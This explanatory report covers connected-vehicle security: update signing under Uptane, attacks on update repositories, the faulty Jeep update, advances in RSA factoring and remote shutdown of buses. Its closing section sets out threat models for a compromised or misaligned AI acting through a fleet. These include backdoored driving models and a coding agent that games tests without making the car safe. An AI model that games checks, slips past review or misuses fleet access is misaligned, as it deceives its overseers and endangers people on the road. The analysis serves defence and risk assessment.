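Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 reported vulnerabilities in 2026. They warn that the weak points have moved from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services it relies on, according to Göteborgs universitet's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*. The Curry disclosures fit this pattern. The university's announcement also raises the possibility of a hacker taking over the driving remotely, but no known break-in through apps and cloud services has done this.

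*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) places 321 flaws, or 49.5 per cent of its collection, outside the vehicle. Of those, 245 were in cloud platforms (about 38 per cent of the whole collection), most of the others were in apps, and a few were in charging stations. The paper also cites a finding that each connected car uses 5.1 cloud platforms on average, so even a manufacturer whose own back end is secure may depend on several other platforms.

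The number of flaws a study reports depends heavily on its sources and on what it counts as automotive software, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean that cars are more vulnerable. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) found 1,663 flaws reported between 2018 and September 2024, about four times as many as the Gothenburg and Chalmers researchers examined.

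These figures cover reported vulnerabilities, not hacked cars. A reported vulnerability is a weakness that somebody found and described, often a researcher who then helped to fix it. A simple count gives the same weight to a flaw in a component used in a few hundred cars as to a flaw in a server that commands millions. The number of reports also depends on where researchers look. They can test a website from home without buying a car, so a rising share of flaws in apps and cloud services may partly reflect more people looking there. Companies can also repair a server without a recall or any public notice, so the flaws they find and fix themselves may never enter a collection.

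## How do over-the-air updates work, and what does signing them prevent?

A manufacturer builds, tests and approves new software, then signs it and sends it to selected vehicles, which check the signature before installing it. Signing prevents outsiders from installing software that the manufacturer never approved. It does not protect against approved software that is faulty or malicious. In October 2025, for example, some Jeep owners received a faulty update.

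The checks on updates matter more than those on remote commands, because an update can rewrite the software that brakes and steers.

### From build to installation

The steps below use a software update for a brake control unit as an example. They largely follow the standard and accompanying deployment guide published by Uptane, an open project for securing vehicle updates. Manufacturers differ in the details.

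1. **Build.** The supplier of the brake unit produces an image, which is the file the unit will run, and delivers it to the manufacturer. Staff at both companies confirm by a separate route, such as a video call, that the right file arrived.
2. **Test.** The manufacturer tries the image on vehicles it keeps for the purpose.
3. **Approval.** Staff decide whether to release the image, and a careful company divides that decision between several people. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, the company's update process also needs official approval.
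4. **Signing.** The holders of the signing keys sign a description of the image. In Uptane's guide they do this before the final tests, so the test vehicles run the same checks as customers' cars.
5. **Selection.** Each car reports which software its control units are running. A server compares the report with a database, works out which images are compatible with one another and picks the units to update. The manufacturer can release the update in stages, so that a fault shows up in a few cars first.
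6. **Download.** One control unit, the Primary, downloads files for itself and for the other units, called Secondaries. It also monitors the download speed, because an attacker could hold back a security fix by slowing the transfer almost to a halt.
7. **Verification.** The car checks the signatures, the expiry dates, the version numbers, the type of hardware and the image itself.
8. **Installation.** The brake unit installs the image when the car is in a safe state, such as parked, and preferably after saving a copy of the old software.
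9. **Report or rollback.** If the installation fails, the unit can go back to the saved copy. Either way, it reports which version it now runs.

Step 9 is harder for small control units. Some don't have enough memory for a second software image and must overwrite their working software with the new version, so the backup has to be stored elsewhere in the car.

The signature in step 4 relies on a hash and a pair of keys. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The key holder uses a private key to compute a signature from the image's hash. Every car holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The check fails if somebody has altered the image since it was signed, or made the signature without the private key.

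A single signature still leaves gaps. An attacker could send a car an old version of its software that the manufacturer signed before fixing a flaw in it. And if one key signs everything, whoever steals that key can sign software for the whole fleet. Uptane tries to close both gaps.

### Two repositories and four roles

Many in the industry consider Uptane the de facto standard, according to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025).

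Two cars of the same model may contain different parts, so a manufacturer wants to choose updates for each car individually. That requires a server that can sign new instructions at any moment, which means keeping signing keys online, where an intruder on that server could use them. Uptane therefore splits the work between two repositories, each with its own keys.

The Image repository holds every approved image. The people who run it may change its contents only every two weeks or once a month, and they keep its most important keys offline, for instance on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The Director repository is automated. It reads each car's report, selects images for that car and signs the instructions with online keys. A control unit that performs the full set of checks will install an image only if both repositories list it.

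Each repository divides signing among four roles, each of which signs one kind of information. The key counts below are examples from Uptane's guide. "5 of 8" means that signing requires any five of the role's eight keys.

| Role | What it signs | Image repository | Director repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys are valid for every role, and how many must sign | 5 of 8, offline | 5 of 8, offline |
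| Targets | The name, size and hash of each image | 3 of 4, offline | One key, online |
| Snapshot | Which Targets files belong together | 1 of 2, online or offline | One key, online |
| Timestamp | Which Snapshot is the latest | 1 of 2, online or offline | One key, online |

These thresholds help only if the keys are kept in different places. If eight administrators each hold one Root key, an attacker would have to steal keys from five of them. The Director's online roles get a single key each because an intruder who controlled the server could use every key on it.

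Snapshot and Timestamp deal with attacks that use only genuine files. In a freeze attack, an attacker keeps sending a car an old but properly signed set of files so that it never detects a newer one. In a mix-and-match attack, a car receives images that are each valid but don't work together. Short expiry times limit freeze attacks, and the guide suggests about a day for the Director's online roles and about a year for Root. The expiry check works only if the car has the correct time, and the guide advises against taking it from GPS because attackers can fake civilian GPS signals.

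Not every control unit can carry out all these checks. In **full verification**, the unit checks the time, then the Director's Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets files. If those list a new image, the unit checks the same four files from the Image repository and confirms that both repositories give the same name, length and hash for the image. **Partial verification** covers only the time and the Director's Targets file, so a slow chip can do it by checking a single signature. The Primary must always perform full verification, and Secondaries should if they can.

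### What survives a stolen key or server

Suppose a manufacturer uses the key numbers in the table, and an attacker wants to put malicious software on its cars' brake units.

An attacker who breaks into the Director and gains its three online keys can send every car a correctly signed instruction to install a malicious image. A brake unit with full verification checks for that image in the Image repository's files, finds no match and rejects it. The attacker can still do damage with genuine images, by withholding a security fix or choosing incompatible versions, and may also be able to install older, flawed versions. Uptane lets the manufacturer attach a release counter to each image, and a unit rejects any image with a lower counter than its current one. This helps only if the manufacturer has raised the counter since the flawed version.

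Brake units with partial verification are more vulnerable. The Primary would normally reject the malicious image before passing it on, but an attacker who could also send messages on the car's internal network could deliver the image directly, and the brake unit would find a valid Director signature.

If the attacker breaks into the Image repository instead, the Director still selects only the manufacturer's chosen images. The Targets keys are offline, so the attacker can't add anything to the approved list. The attacker could block updates by deleting files, but cars would reject an altered image. An attacker who steals one of the four Targets keys can't do anything with it alone, and the Root key holders can cancel the stolen key.

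A supplier's key is an easier target. Manufacturers can let a supplier sign images for its own parts, and under the guide's minimum, a signature from either of two keys is enough. A thief with one of the brake supplier's keys could therefore sign a malicious brake image. The thief would also need control of the Image repository to publish the image and of the Director to select it for installation. The stolen key would not work for other suppliers' parts, but a malicious brake image could cause a crash on its own.

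Uptane's standard assumes that an attacker may control one repository but never both. An attacker who controlled the Director and held enough of the Image repository's keys could install anything on any unit. Recovery would then be slow, as in the 2015 Jeep recall. The guide recommends bringing every car in for a manual update, because a manufacturer usually can't be sure that a compromised control unit has accepted a remote repair.

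### What the formal proofs cover

Hagen and colleagues review an automated analysis from 2024 that rediscovered all five known vulnerabilities in Uptane's design and found six more, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged. Uptane's protection also depends on how it is implemented. An earlier team tested its reference software and showed that freeze attacks become feasible when programmers leave out defences such as the expiry check.

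Hagen and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars tried to prove that the design of a different framework, UniSUF, meets its security requirements. UniSUF prepares a separate package for each car, with encrypted instructions and the keys needed to follow them. The software itself is stored in a repository. During installation the car goes offline and unlocks the control unit that needs the update.

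The team described this process in ProVerif, a program that looks for any sequence of messages by which an attacker could break a stated rule. The attacker in such a model can read, change, delay and insert messages on unprotected links, but can't break the encryption. ProVerif verified four requirements:

- The attacker never learns the secret keys or the software.
- Every key, instruction and image comes from its proper source and arrives unaltered.
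- Nobody can reuse material from one update in another.
- The steps happen in the specified order.

The team proved two further requirements by hand: no component processes the same material twice within an update, and every update eventually ends. Both proofs depend heavily on the model's assumptions that components log every message, drop duplicates, and stop when the update expires. A failed update also counts as ended, so the second proof does not show that an update will install successfully.

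The other assumptions limit the result more. In the model, the car already has a trustworthy root certificate, the cryptography is perfect, no components are compromised, and every link is secure except the last one, to the control unit. The model also has only one supplier, one repository and one control unit per car, whereas a modern car may have more than a hundred control units from many suppliers.

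These assumptions exclude most of what happened in the brake example, where the attacker began with a stolen key or server. The UniSUF proof therefore covers less than Uptane is designed to, because it addresses only whether the messages contain a loophole when every participant behaves properly. That is still worth knowing, and the checks took only about two seconds on a laptop. According to the paper, its guarantees do not automatically carry over to a real implementation.

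### Proving what a car is running

A manufacturer also needs to know whether an update arrived. Under Uptane, each control unit signs a report of the software it runs, and the Primary bundles these reports for the server. An attacker who extracts a unit's key can sign false reports, so a car with altered software could appear unaltered.

Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues (2026), in *zk-ScalHard*, propose tying these reports to the hardware. A circuit called a physical unclonable function can turn the tiny manufacturing differences between chips into a secret number for each chip. The chip regenerates the number when it needs it, so a thief has no stored key to copy from memory. In the proposed system, the secrets exist for about 4.2 seconds at a time.

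Controllers in each part of the car then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. The central computer combines four of these into one proof for the whole car. The manufacturer can confirm the car's identity and software state without receiving a full list of its parts.

For a car with 100 control units, this cut the data sent from 98.6 kilobytes to 809 bytes, and the server's checking time from 15.47 seconds to 2.1. Across a million cars, the checking would take a single server about 24 days instead of 179. The comparison probably overstates the time saved, however, because an ordinary computer can check thousands of signatures a second. Most of the 15 seconds likely comes from Uptane's reference software, and a commercial system should be much faster. The reduction in data is more convincing because it follows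 from sending one proof instead of 100 separate reports.

This kind of proof, known as attestation, can confirm that a car runs exactly the software the manufacturer approved, but not that the software is safe. It would help a manufacturer find cars that missed an update or that someone has tampered with.

### When the approved software is the problem

A signature proves who approved an update and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is safe. The Uptane standard excludes malware inside a trusted package from its scope, along with attacks on the systems that store and build the code, and refers manufacturers to other tools for those problems.

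An attacker who can alter the code before step 4 therefore does not need to steal keys. The manufacturer's own staff would sign the altered image, both repositories would list it, and every car would verify it successfully. The signature thresholds help only if the keyholders can notice that the software is wrong, and five keyholders who all rely on the same test report are little more likely to notice than one.

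In the clearest recent example, which involved no attacker, an update went out to Jeep's 4xe plug-in hybrids on Friday 10 October 2025. Some Wrangler owners soon reported error messages and sudden loss of power while driving, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* describes engines shutting down on the highway, and vehicles that displayed an instruction to shift into park and then would not go back into drive.

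NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer FCA US filed, supports the owners' accounts. It covers 24,238 Wranglers from model years 2023 to 2025 and says that the fault could cut drive power without warning while the vehicle was moving. It estimates that all of the recalled vehicles had the defect, though not all of them necessarily lost power. NHTSA had more than 200 complaints by 14 October, and FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries as of 15 October.

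The fault started in the telematics unit, which has no direct role in driving. Its new software could leave communication with the hybrid control processor incomplete, and that processor might then reset while the vehicle was moving. A test of either unit alone could easily have missed the problem. A manufacturer that saves its strictest checks for brake and engine software may also be applying them too narrowly if a modem fault can stop the car.

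FCA US's report does not give the time when the company stopped sending the update. The company opened its investigation on 14 October, four days after the release and on the same day that the American and Canadian authorities contacted it. It decided on a recall on 16 October and filed the report on 17 October. By then, within a week of the release, it had changed a setting on its servers as an interim fix to prevent further power loss, though the report gives no time for that change either. A permanent repair took longer. In *Important Safety Recall*, an interim letter, FCA US told owners that the parts for the repair were not yet available.

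In this episode, central control caused a fleet-wide fault and then helped contain it. FCA US could reduce the danger without waiting for 24,238 owners to visit a dealer. But the complaints came from people whose vehicles had already failed, some of them in traffic. An attacker who planned the same effect could have set it to begin in every vehicle at once, leaving no early failures for the company to notice.

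#### Why going back is difficult

The rollback in step 9 happens when an installation fails, but a faulty update may install successfully. Under Uptane, the car's defences can then prevent the manufacturer from reinstalling the previous version, because a unit that rejects outdated software from an attacker will also reject it from the manufacturer.

Uptane's guide describes two ways to let vehicles return to an older version. A manufacturer can leave the release counter unchanged for every version, which makes going back easy but also lets an intruder in the Director reinstall old versions. The guide advises against this and recommends raising the counter whenever a new version fixes something important. To go back past such a fix, the holders of the offline keys must sign the old image again with a higher counter. That takes longer in an emergency, when people have to fetch keys from several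 safes, but it prevents an intruder with only the online keys from reinstalling a dangerous version.

### Signatures have to last as long as the car

A car sold in 2026 could still be on the road in 2045, so its signature scheme has to remain secure that long, or the manufacturer has to be able to replace it. If someone learns to calculate private keys from public ones, most of Uptane's protections fail together. Every car contains the public keys, so an attacker could get them by buying one car, and spreading eight keys among eight administrators wouldn't help because the attacker could calculate all eight.

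RSA, a widely used scheme, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors, which gets harder as the number gets longer. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures for older 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves, but keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

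Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold cut in computation, but forging one signature still takes about four billion queries. Those queries are presumably requests to a system that holds the private key. An attacker could not make them if the manufacturer kept its key offline and used it once a month. Factoring is the greater worry for vehicles because the attacker needs only the public key.

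Factoring records have been falling quickly. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit number. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or the work of 30 graphics processors for a year, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). It was the second record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). By the usual formula for the best general factoring method, a 1024-bit number would take roughly 30 times as much work, or about 900 GPU-years, which a government or a large company could afford. A 2048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit one.

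None of this shows that any particular vehicle uses 1024-bit RSA to check its updates. Manufacturers rarely publish which signature scheme they use, and Uptane leaves that choice to them. The risk is greatest for older cars whose designers chose a short key to suit a slow chip and provided no way to replace the key.

Choosing a stronger scheme today doesn't remove the need to change it later. In December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat, and that there is no public evidence that anyone has broken 2048-bit RSA. Newer schemes have had setbacks too. Anthropic reported that a researcher used its Mythos Preview model to develop an attack on HAWK, a candidate for signatures that resist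 quantum computers. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, which reduces an attacker's work to its square root because each bit of key doubles that work.

Uptane allows keys and signature algorithms to be replaced. Its files name the algorithm that each key uses, and the Root role can cancel old keys and introduce new ones. The control unit still needs software that can check the new kind of signature, and enough memory and speed to run it. Replacing keys is hardest on units that do only partial verification, because they don't process Root files. Uptane's guide says these units have no truly secure way to cancel a key, and suggests giving them new Root information inside a new image.

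Cars accept a new set of Root keys only if the old Root keys have also signed it, so a manufacturer has to switch to a new signature scheme while the old one is still secure. Once an attacker can forge the old signatures, a car can't distinguish the manufacturer's new keys from the attacker's. A car that is offline throughout the switch, such as one stored for years in a garage with no signal, will still accept the old scheme when it reconnects.

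## Can manufacturers stop vehicles they have already sold?

Many manufacturers can stop vehicles they have already sold, and some offer this as a paid service. General Motors has been able to slow stolen cars remotely since 2009, and in 2022 someone remotely locked harvesters that Russian troops had taken from Ukraine. Whether a manufacturer could shut down a city's buses is less certain. A Norwegian test in 2025 found a connection that would probably allow this, but the testers did not report using the connection to stop a bus.

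Someone with a valid login can do all of this without breaking in, and sending such commands is often part of their job.

### Stopping stolen vehicles

General Motors introduced Stolen Vehicle Slowdown on its 2009 models through OnStar, its connected-car service. The owner reports the theft to the police, and OnStar locates the car by GPS. Once officers have the car in sight and judge the road safe, OnStar's staff send a command that reduces engine power and gradually slows the car. The brakes and steering keep working. A related command prevents the engine from restarting after the driver switches it off. Police in Visalia, California, used Stolen Vehicle Slowdown to end a chase in October 2009.

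General Motors built a command that slows a car while someone is driving it. The researchers who broke into manufacturers' servers from 2022 onwards only started and stopped parked cars. OnStar's staff must have a police request before they send the slowing command, but the car presumably can't detect whether there was one.

The best-known wartime case involves farm machines. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 of them, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Trackers showed that some had travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. CNN relied on an unnamed Ukrainian businessman, and it is unclear whether the dealer or the manufacturer sent the command. The thieves could still sell the locked machines for parts.

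The same lock would have worked just as well against a Ukrainian farmer in the middle of the harvest.

### The bus in the mine

Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the neighbouring county of Akershus, has bought mostly Chinese electric buses in recent years. In summer 2025 it examined a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It wanted to know whether the buses could spy on people and whether a supplier could interfere with them remotely.

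The test took place in a disused mine west of Oslo to block external signals, according to the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). A bus on a city street is within range of mobile masts, Wi-Fi networks and satellites. Underground, the testers could presumably choose what the bus connected to and observe what it sent.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that neither bus tested had cameras connected to the internet. The VDL could not receive over-the-air (OTA) updates, but the Yutong could. Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, including access to the control system for the battery and power supply. It connected over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card.

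Ruter inferred from this that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable, but it did not report an actual shutdown. The Associated Press headline that tests showed the buses can be stopped is therefore too strong. The findings also do not show what would happen to a moving bus or whether one action could stop many buses at once. Ruter said that nobody could drive the buses remotely.

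Still, the inference is reasonable. An electric bus can't move without battery power, and the faulty Jeep update of October 2025 cut drive power by accident, so a manufacturer could plausibly do something similar on purpose.

The testers also found weaknesses in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has fixed them. Ruter did not publish what an intruder could have reached through them. An intruder may be able to use access meant for a trustworthy supplier, as with the tracking firm Spireon.

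#### What Ruter did next

Ruter announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and began developing firewalls to keep control local. It also began working on a way to delay signals to the buses so that it could inspect updates before they arrived. This was fairly easy on the Yutong bus because its systems were not closely integrated and only one route connected its critical functions to the outside. Ruter expects later generations of buses to be harder to secure.

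Ruter kept its Chinese buses. In August 2026 it was running more than 300 of them, from Yutong and its rival BYD (Viseth, 2026, *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*). Its communications director, Elisabeth Skarsbø Moen, said that electric buses were hard to get in Europe, though she expected that to improve within two to five years.

Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, point out that the 2025 test did not demonstrate removing the SIM card, which some had proposed as a simple solution. They expected tests of that measure in autumn 2026 and warned that it would not be so simple. Arild Tjomsland works at the University of South-Eastern Norway and on Lion Cage, a project they name alongside the bus research.

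### What Yutong denies

Yutong called remote interference "technically impossible". According to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, the company said its update system had no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. It also said updates needed the operator's explicit approval and covered only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

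Part of Yutong's denial is compatible with what Ruter found. In routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025), Yutong says that its European vehicles do not support remote control of acceleration, steering or braking. Ruter never claimed that they did, and a bus can stop without anyone using those functions if it loses power.

The claims about propulsion and the scope of updates are harder to reconcile with Ruter's test, which found remote access to the battery and power supply. Neither is a comfort or interface function. Yutong could argue that the access only allows diagnostics, such as reading the battery's condition, and not changes. A controlled attempt to stop a bus through the update system would be the best way to find out.

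Yutong says that it stores data from its European buses in Germany, but Viseth reports that in Ruter's test the data also ended up in China. This is not direct evidence of whether Yutong can stop a bus, but it is a reason to test the company's other assurances before relying on them.

### The British and Danish reviews

Britain's review took longer than some accounts suggest. RSIS reports that it ended on 3 January 2026 and that officials agreed a remote shutdown was technically possible. But on 8 January a minister told the House of Lords that the government was still looking into the matter (Hansard, *Buses*, 2026), and on 11 March another minister wrote that officials were still investigating (Department for Transport, *Buses*, 2026).

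The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, gave the outcome in a letter of 22 May, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises. Yutong had made just over 600 of the buses in England, about 2 per cent of all buses there and 12 per cent of the electric ones. Alexander considered the risk managed, chiefly because mechanics install updates in a workshop and nobody sends them remotely. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle models in Britain, had found these arrangements in line with the government's security expectations.

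Yutong buses in Britain normally get their software updates in person, but they may still be reachable remotely. Pelican, Yutong's British dealer, introduced the in-person procedure only in 2025. It told routeone that over-the-air (OTA) updates were not available for vehicles sold in the UK, but also that operators unhappy with the OTA functionality could unplug the SIM card. Operators can log in remotely to warm up a bus before a shift. The buses evidently have some kind of connection, and the update procedure doesn't show what that connection can reach.

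The Danish review began with Movia, the country's largest public transport company, which serves Copenhagen and the rest of eastern Denmark. In August 2025, before Ruter published its results, Movia asked the national agency for civil protection whether the Chinese authorities could disable its buses. The reply is attached to Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a briefing from Copenhagen's finance department. The agency knew of no case of anyone remotely disabling an electric bus, Chinese or otherwise. It still advised Movia to consider whether an attacker who compromised a component shared by many buses could use it against part or all of the fleet.

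Movia then commissioned an assessment from the consultancy EY and released it on 16 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that the assessment gave Movia no documented reason to single out Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. Yutong's documents met all the criteria for software updates. However, EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. Movia still planned to seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting.

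| Review | What the reviewers examined | What they established | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, October 2025 | Two buses | Yutong had remote access to battery and power controls | Whether that access could stop a bus in practice |
| Britain, May 2026 | Update procedures | Mechanics install updates in workshops | What the buses' connections could reach |
| Denmark, September 2026 | Questionnaires and documents | No documented reason to treat Chinese buses as riskier | Whether the buses match the documents |

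The three results seem to conflict mainly because the reviewers asked different questions. Neither of the later reviews refutes Ruter's result, which is the best evidence of what a manufacturer can access because it is the only one that came from examining a bus.

### Is this a Chinese problem?

Many of the people closest to the research think concerns about manufacturer control apply to all modern vehicles. Breivik and Tjomsland argue that they arise regardless of a vehicle's origin or fuel. The manufacturer controls an encrypted update process that the owner can't inspect, and driver assistance adds a layer of software between driver and vehicle that only the manufacturer controls. Moen made a similar point about cars, which share more data than buses do. She suggested that anyone worried about naivety should consider the cars Norwegians already own.

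The test supports this view more than the headlines about it did. The Yutong was new and the VDL was three years old, so the difference between them may reflect age more than the manufacturer's nationality. Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports* notes that European models such as the new Mercedes eIntouro are also getting over-the-air updates.

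It is not obvious which buses count as Chinese. Movia had 420 buses from Chinese manufacturers in daily service in 2025, but press reports put the number at 469. The difference matches Movia's 49 buses from Ebusco, a Dutch company that has its vehicles assembled in China, mostly from Chinese parts. According to one version of Movia's statement, the problem affects all devices with Chinese electronics, but the version that the Associated Press received by email refers to all devices with "these kind of electronics".

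A manufacturer's home country still matters because it determines which government can put pressure on the company. The Danish agency told Movia that any component could have a weakness, regardless of who made it. But it also listed China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, as a factor in judging whether a supplier is high-risk. An Australian legislator, in the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Answer to question on notice*, asked about a foreign government ordering a manufacturer to disable a bus fleet through an update. A Dutch or German manufacturer may have the same technical power over its buses, but Norway has much less reason to fear how the Dutch or German government would use it.

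### When access outlives the job, or the service fails

In early 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or their horns kept sounding. All had bought from Texas Auto Center, a dealership that fitted a device under the dashboard so that it could disable the ignition or sound the horn if a customer fell behind on payments. Wired reported that police arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealership had laid off the month before. The dealership had closed his account, but police said he used a colleague's login. He allegedly began with customers he knew by name and then worked through a list of about 1,100 in alphabetical order.

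The device could not stop a running engine, so the harm was limited to missed work and towing bills. The dealership at first assumed the cars had mechanical faults. The trouble lasted about five days, until the dealership reset its employees' passwords. Server records led the police to the suspect, who apparently needed no technical skill beyond knowing how to use the dealership's system.

Connected cars may stop without anyone deciding to stop them. In late November and early December 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia would not start or lost engine power. Rolf, a large Russian dealer group, said that the cars had lost contact with their factory-fitted satellite alarm service and that the alarm had blocked the engines. Some owners got their cars going again by disconnecting the battery or disabling the alarm. Rolf did not rule out a deliberate act, but nobody has published evidence of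 one, and the cause remains unclear.

The alarm's design makes sense because thieves may jam its signal before driving away. But it also means that an outage anywhere between the car and the service can immobilise the car. Cutting the connection would protect a bus from an unwanted command but may immobilise one of these Porsches.

### Do reputation and law deter abuse?

People often argue that no manufacturer would destroy its own business by disabling its customers' vehicles, and for Yutong in peacetime this is a strong argument. *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* (Kok, 2026) reports that the company's overseas revenue exceeded its domestic sales for the first time in 2025. EconoTimes puts revenue from buses sold abroad at 21.11 billion yuan, or 58 per cent of Yutong's bus revenue. One proven shutdown in Oslo could put much of that revenue at risk, and the company would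 probably also face lawsuits and exclusion from public contracts.

The argument that lost sales deter a shutdown works for people and companies with a future in the market. It is much weaker for an employee who has just lost their job and no longer cares about the company's sales. Criminal law still applies to them, and a former employee was arrested in Texas, but only after more than 100 cars had stopped. An intruder in a country that won't extradite has little to fear from lost sales or prosecution, and a misaligned AI has no obvious reason to care about either. Deterrence can't prevent a service failure like the one in Russia.

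A government at war may also care less about a bus company's exports than the company does. Breivik and Tjomsland say that Norway wrote its existing requirements for buses when people assumed everyone put economic interests first. If relations collapse, sanctions may close the market anyway, leaving the company few foreign sales to protect. Porsche, for example, had stopped delivering cars to Russia in 2022, more than three years before the immobilisations. That doesn't suggest that Porsche caused them, but it means the fear of losing Russian customers was no longer much of a safeguard.

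Buyers can't respond quickly, either. Movia's contracts with bus operators run for up to 14 years, with the last ending in 2041, and it can't demand different buses partway through. It could refuse to order more buses from a manufacturer it no longer trusted, but it would still depend on the ones it had.

Deterrence also depends on people finding out who was responsible. A manufacturer could present a deliberate shutdown as a faulty update, and the Jeep episode shows that real faults can look much the same. The excuse would be less convincing if every bus in a capital stopped on the first morning of a war. But by then, damage to the company's reputation might not matter to whoever gave the order. Customers would disconnect their remaining vehicles after one such shutdown, so a government would have reason to save it for a crisis. A city would also need its buses most in a crisis, since Norway's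 National Security Authority points out that buses may have to evacuate people.

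## How could a compromised or misaligned AI act through a fleet?

An AI could break into a manufacturer's servers from outside, or misuse access it was given for a job such as writing vehicle software, driving the cars or dispatching them. There is no known case of a compromised or misaligned AI harming anyone through a fleet. The best evidence that one could comes from experiments in which researchers planted hidden behaviour in driving models. For most of the other routes, the evidence is what people have already done with similar access.

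### Five positions an AI could hold

In the table, "experiment" means researchers have tried it. "Argument" means it follows from how the systems work, but nobody has publicly shown it.

| Position | Access it would need | Main barrier today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | A flaw in the servers or a working staff login | Login checks, quick repairs, signing keys kept offline | Experiments by people; argument for an AI acting alone |
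| Software or operations agent at a manufacturer | Permission to change code or run the servers | Human review, testing, separate approval and signing | Argument |
| Driving model | None beyond its job, though an attacker would have to alter the model or its training | Testing before release | Experiments, mostly in simulators and on recorded video |
| In-car assistant | A route from the cabin computer to the control networks | The gateway and a limited list of functions | Argument |
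| Dispatcher of driverless vehicles | Authority to assign trips, set operating limits or answer cars' questions | The driving system in each car | An incident involving human error; argument for an AI |

Only an outside intruder has to break in. Manufacturers and operators deliberately give coding agents, driving models, assistants and dispatch software their access, so stricter login checks would do little to protect against them. An attacker could also use an AI as a tool to carry out an ordinary break-in faster, but that AI would be neither compromised nor misaligned.

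### Breaking in from outside

An AI intruder would need the same things human intruders have needed, and would face the same limits once inside. With customer accounts, it could unlock and start cars but not steer them, and altered software would still need the manufacturer's signature.

Researchers have taken over accounts on the live servers of Kia, Subaru and others, so the route is clearly open to people. Their reports describe people doing the work and don't show whether an AI could do it alone. Some striking recent evidence on AI and security flaws comes from the work on RSA cryptography at Google DeepMind and Anthropic in autumn 2026, but people guided both projects and neither involved a vehicle.

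Several of the carmakers' mistakes were much simpler than that, such as a faulty password reset and an administration console that still had its factory password. It is fairly safe to infer that AI systems able to help attack long-studied cryptography can also find mistakes like these, because finding them depends less on mathematics than on patiently checking many websites.

### AI agents inside the manufacturer

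Carmakers already use AI to write driving software. General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors in 2026 that AI generated nearly 90 per cent of the code from the company's autonomy team, according to Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026). The team is working on a version of GM's Super Cruise system, due in 2028, that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. South (2026), in *GM's CEO*, points out that the figure covers only this team's code and that the new code is not yet in customers' cars.

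Companies have good commercial reasons to go further. In an interview reported in *GM Is Building New V8s, EVs, and Self-Driving Cars at Once* (Feder, 2026), senior GM executive Jaclyn McQuaid explained how AI could halve development time. Companies also have more code to write and check. The NIS Cooperation Group cites an increase from 100 million lines per vehicle in 2015 to 200 million in 2020.

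To get a harmful change into cars, a coding agent would need permission to propose changes, and the change would have to get past reviewers, tests and the people who approve and sign the release. GM's tests include a simulator that, according to Barra, can run about 100 years of human driving every day, and the company is testing supervised cars on roads in California and Michigan. That much driving should expose many ordinary mistakes. It is less likely to expose a fault that appears only under a condition nobody thought to simulate, because repeating the same kinds of trip won't produce that condition.

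Code signing wouldn't help either, because the manufacturer would sign the finished software. Experts consulted for the EU assessment raised the related concern that manufacturers verify the content of their own updates. One of the assessment's top risks is a backdoor in an open-source library that many automotive operating systems use. A coding agent that chose its own libraries could introduce such a backdoor by accident, as could a programmer in a hurry.

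A misaligned coding agent could cause a crash without aiming for one. If its developers trained it to produce code that passes tests, it might learn to pass the tests without making the car safe. The concern is theoretical, and no public case shows this happening in vehicle software.

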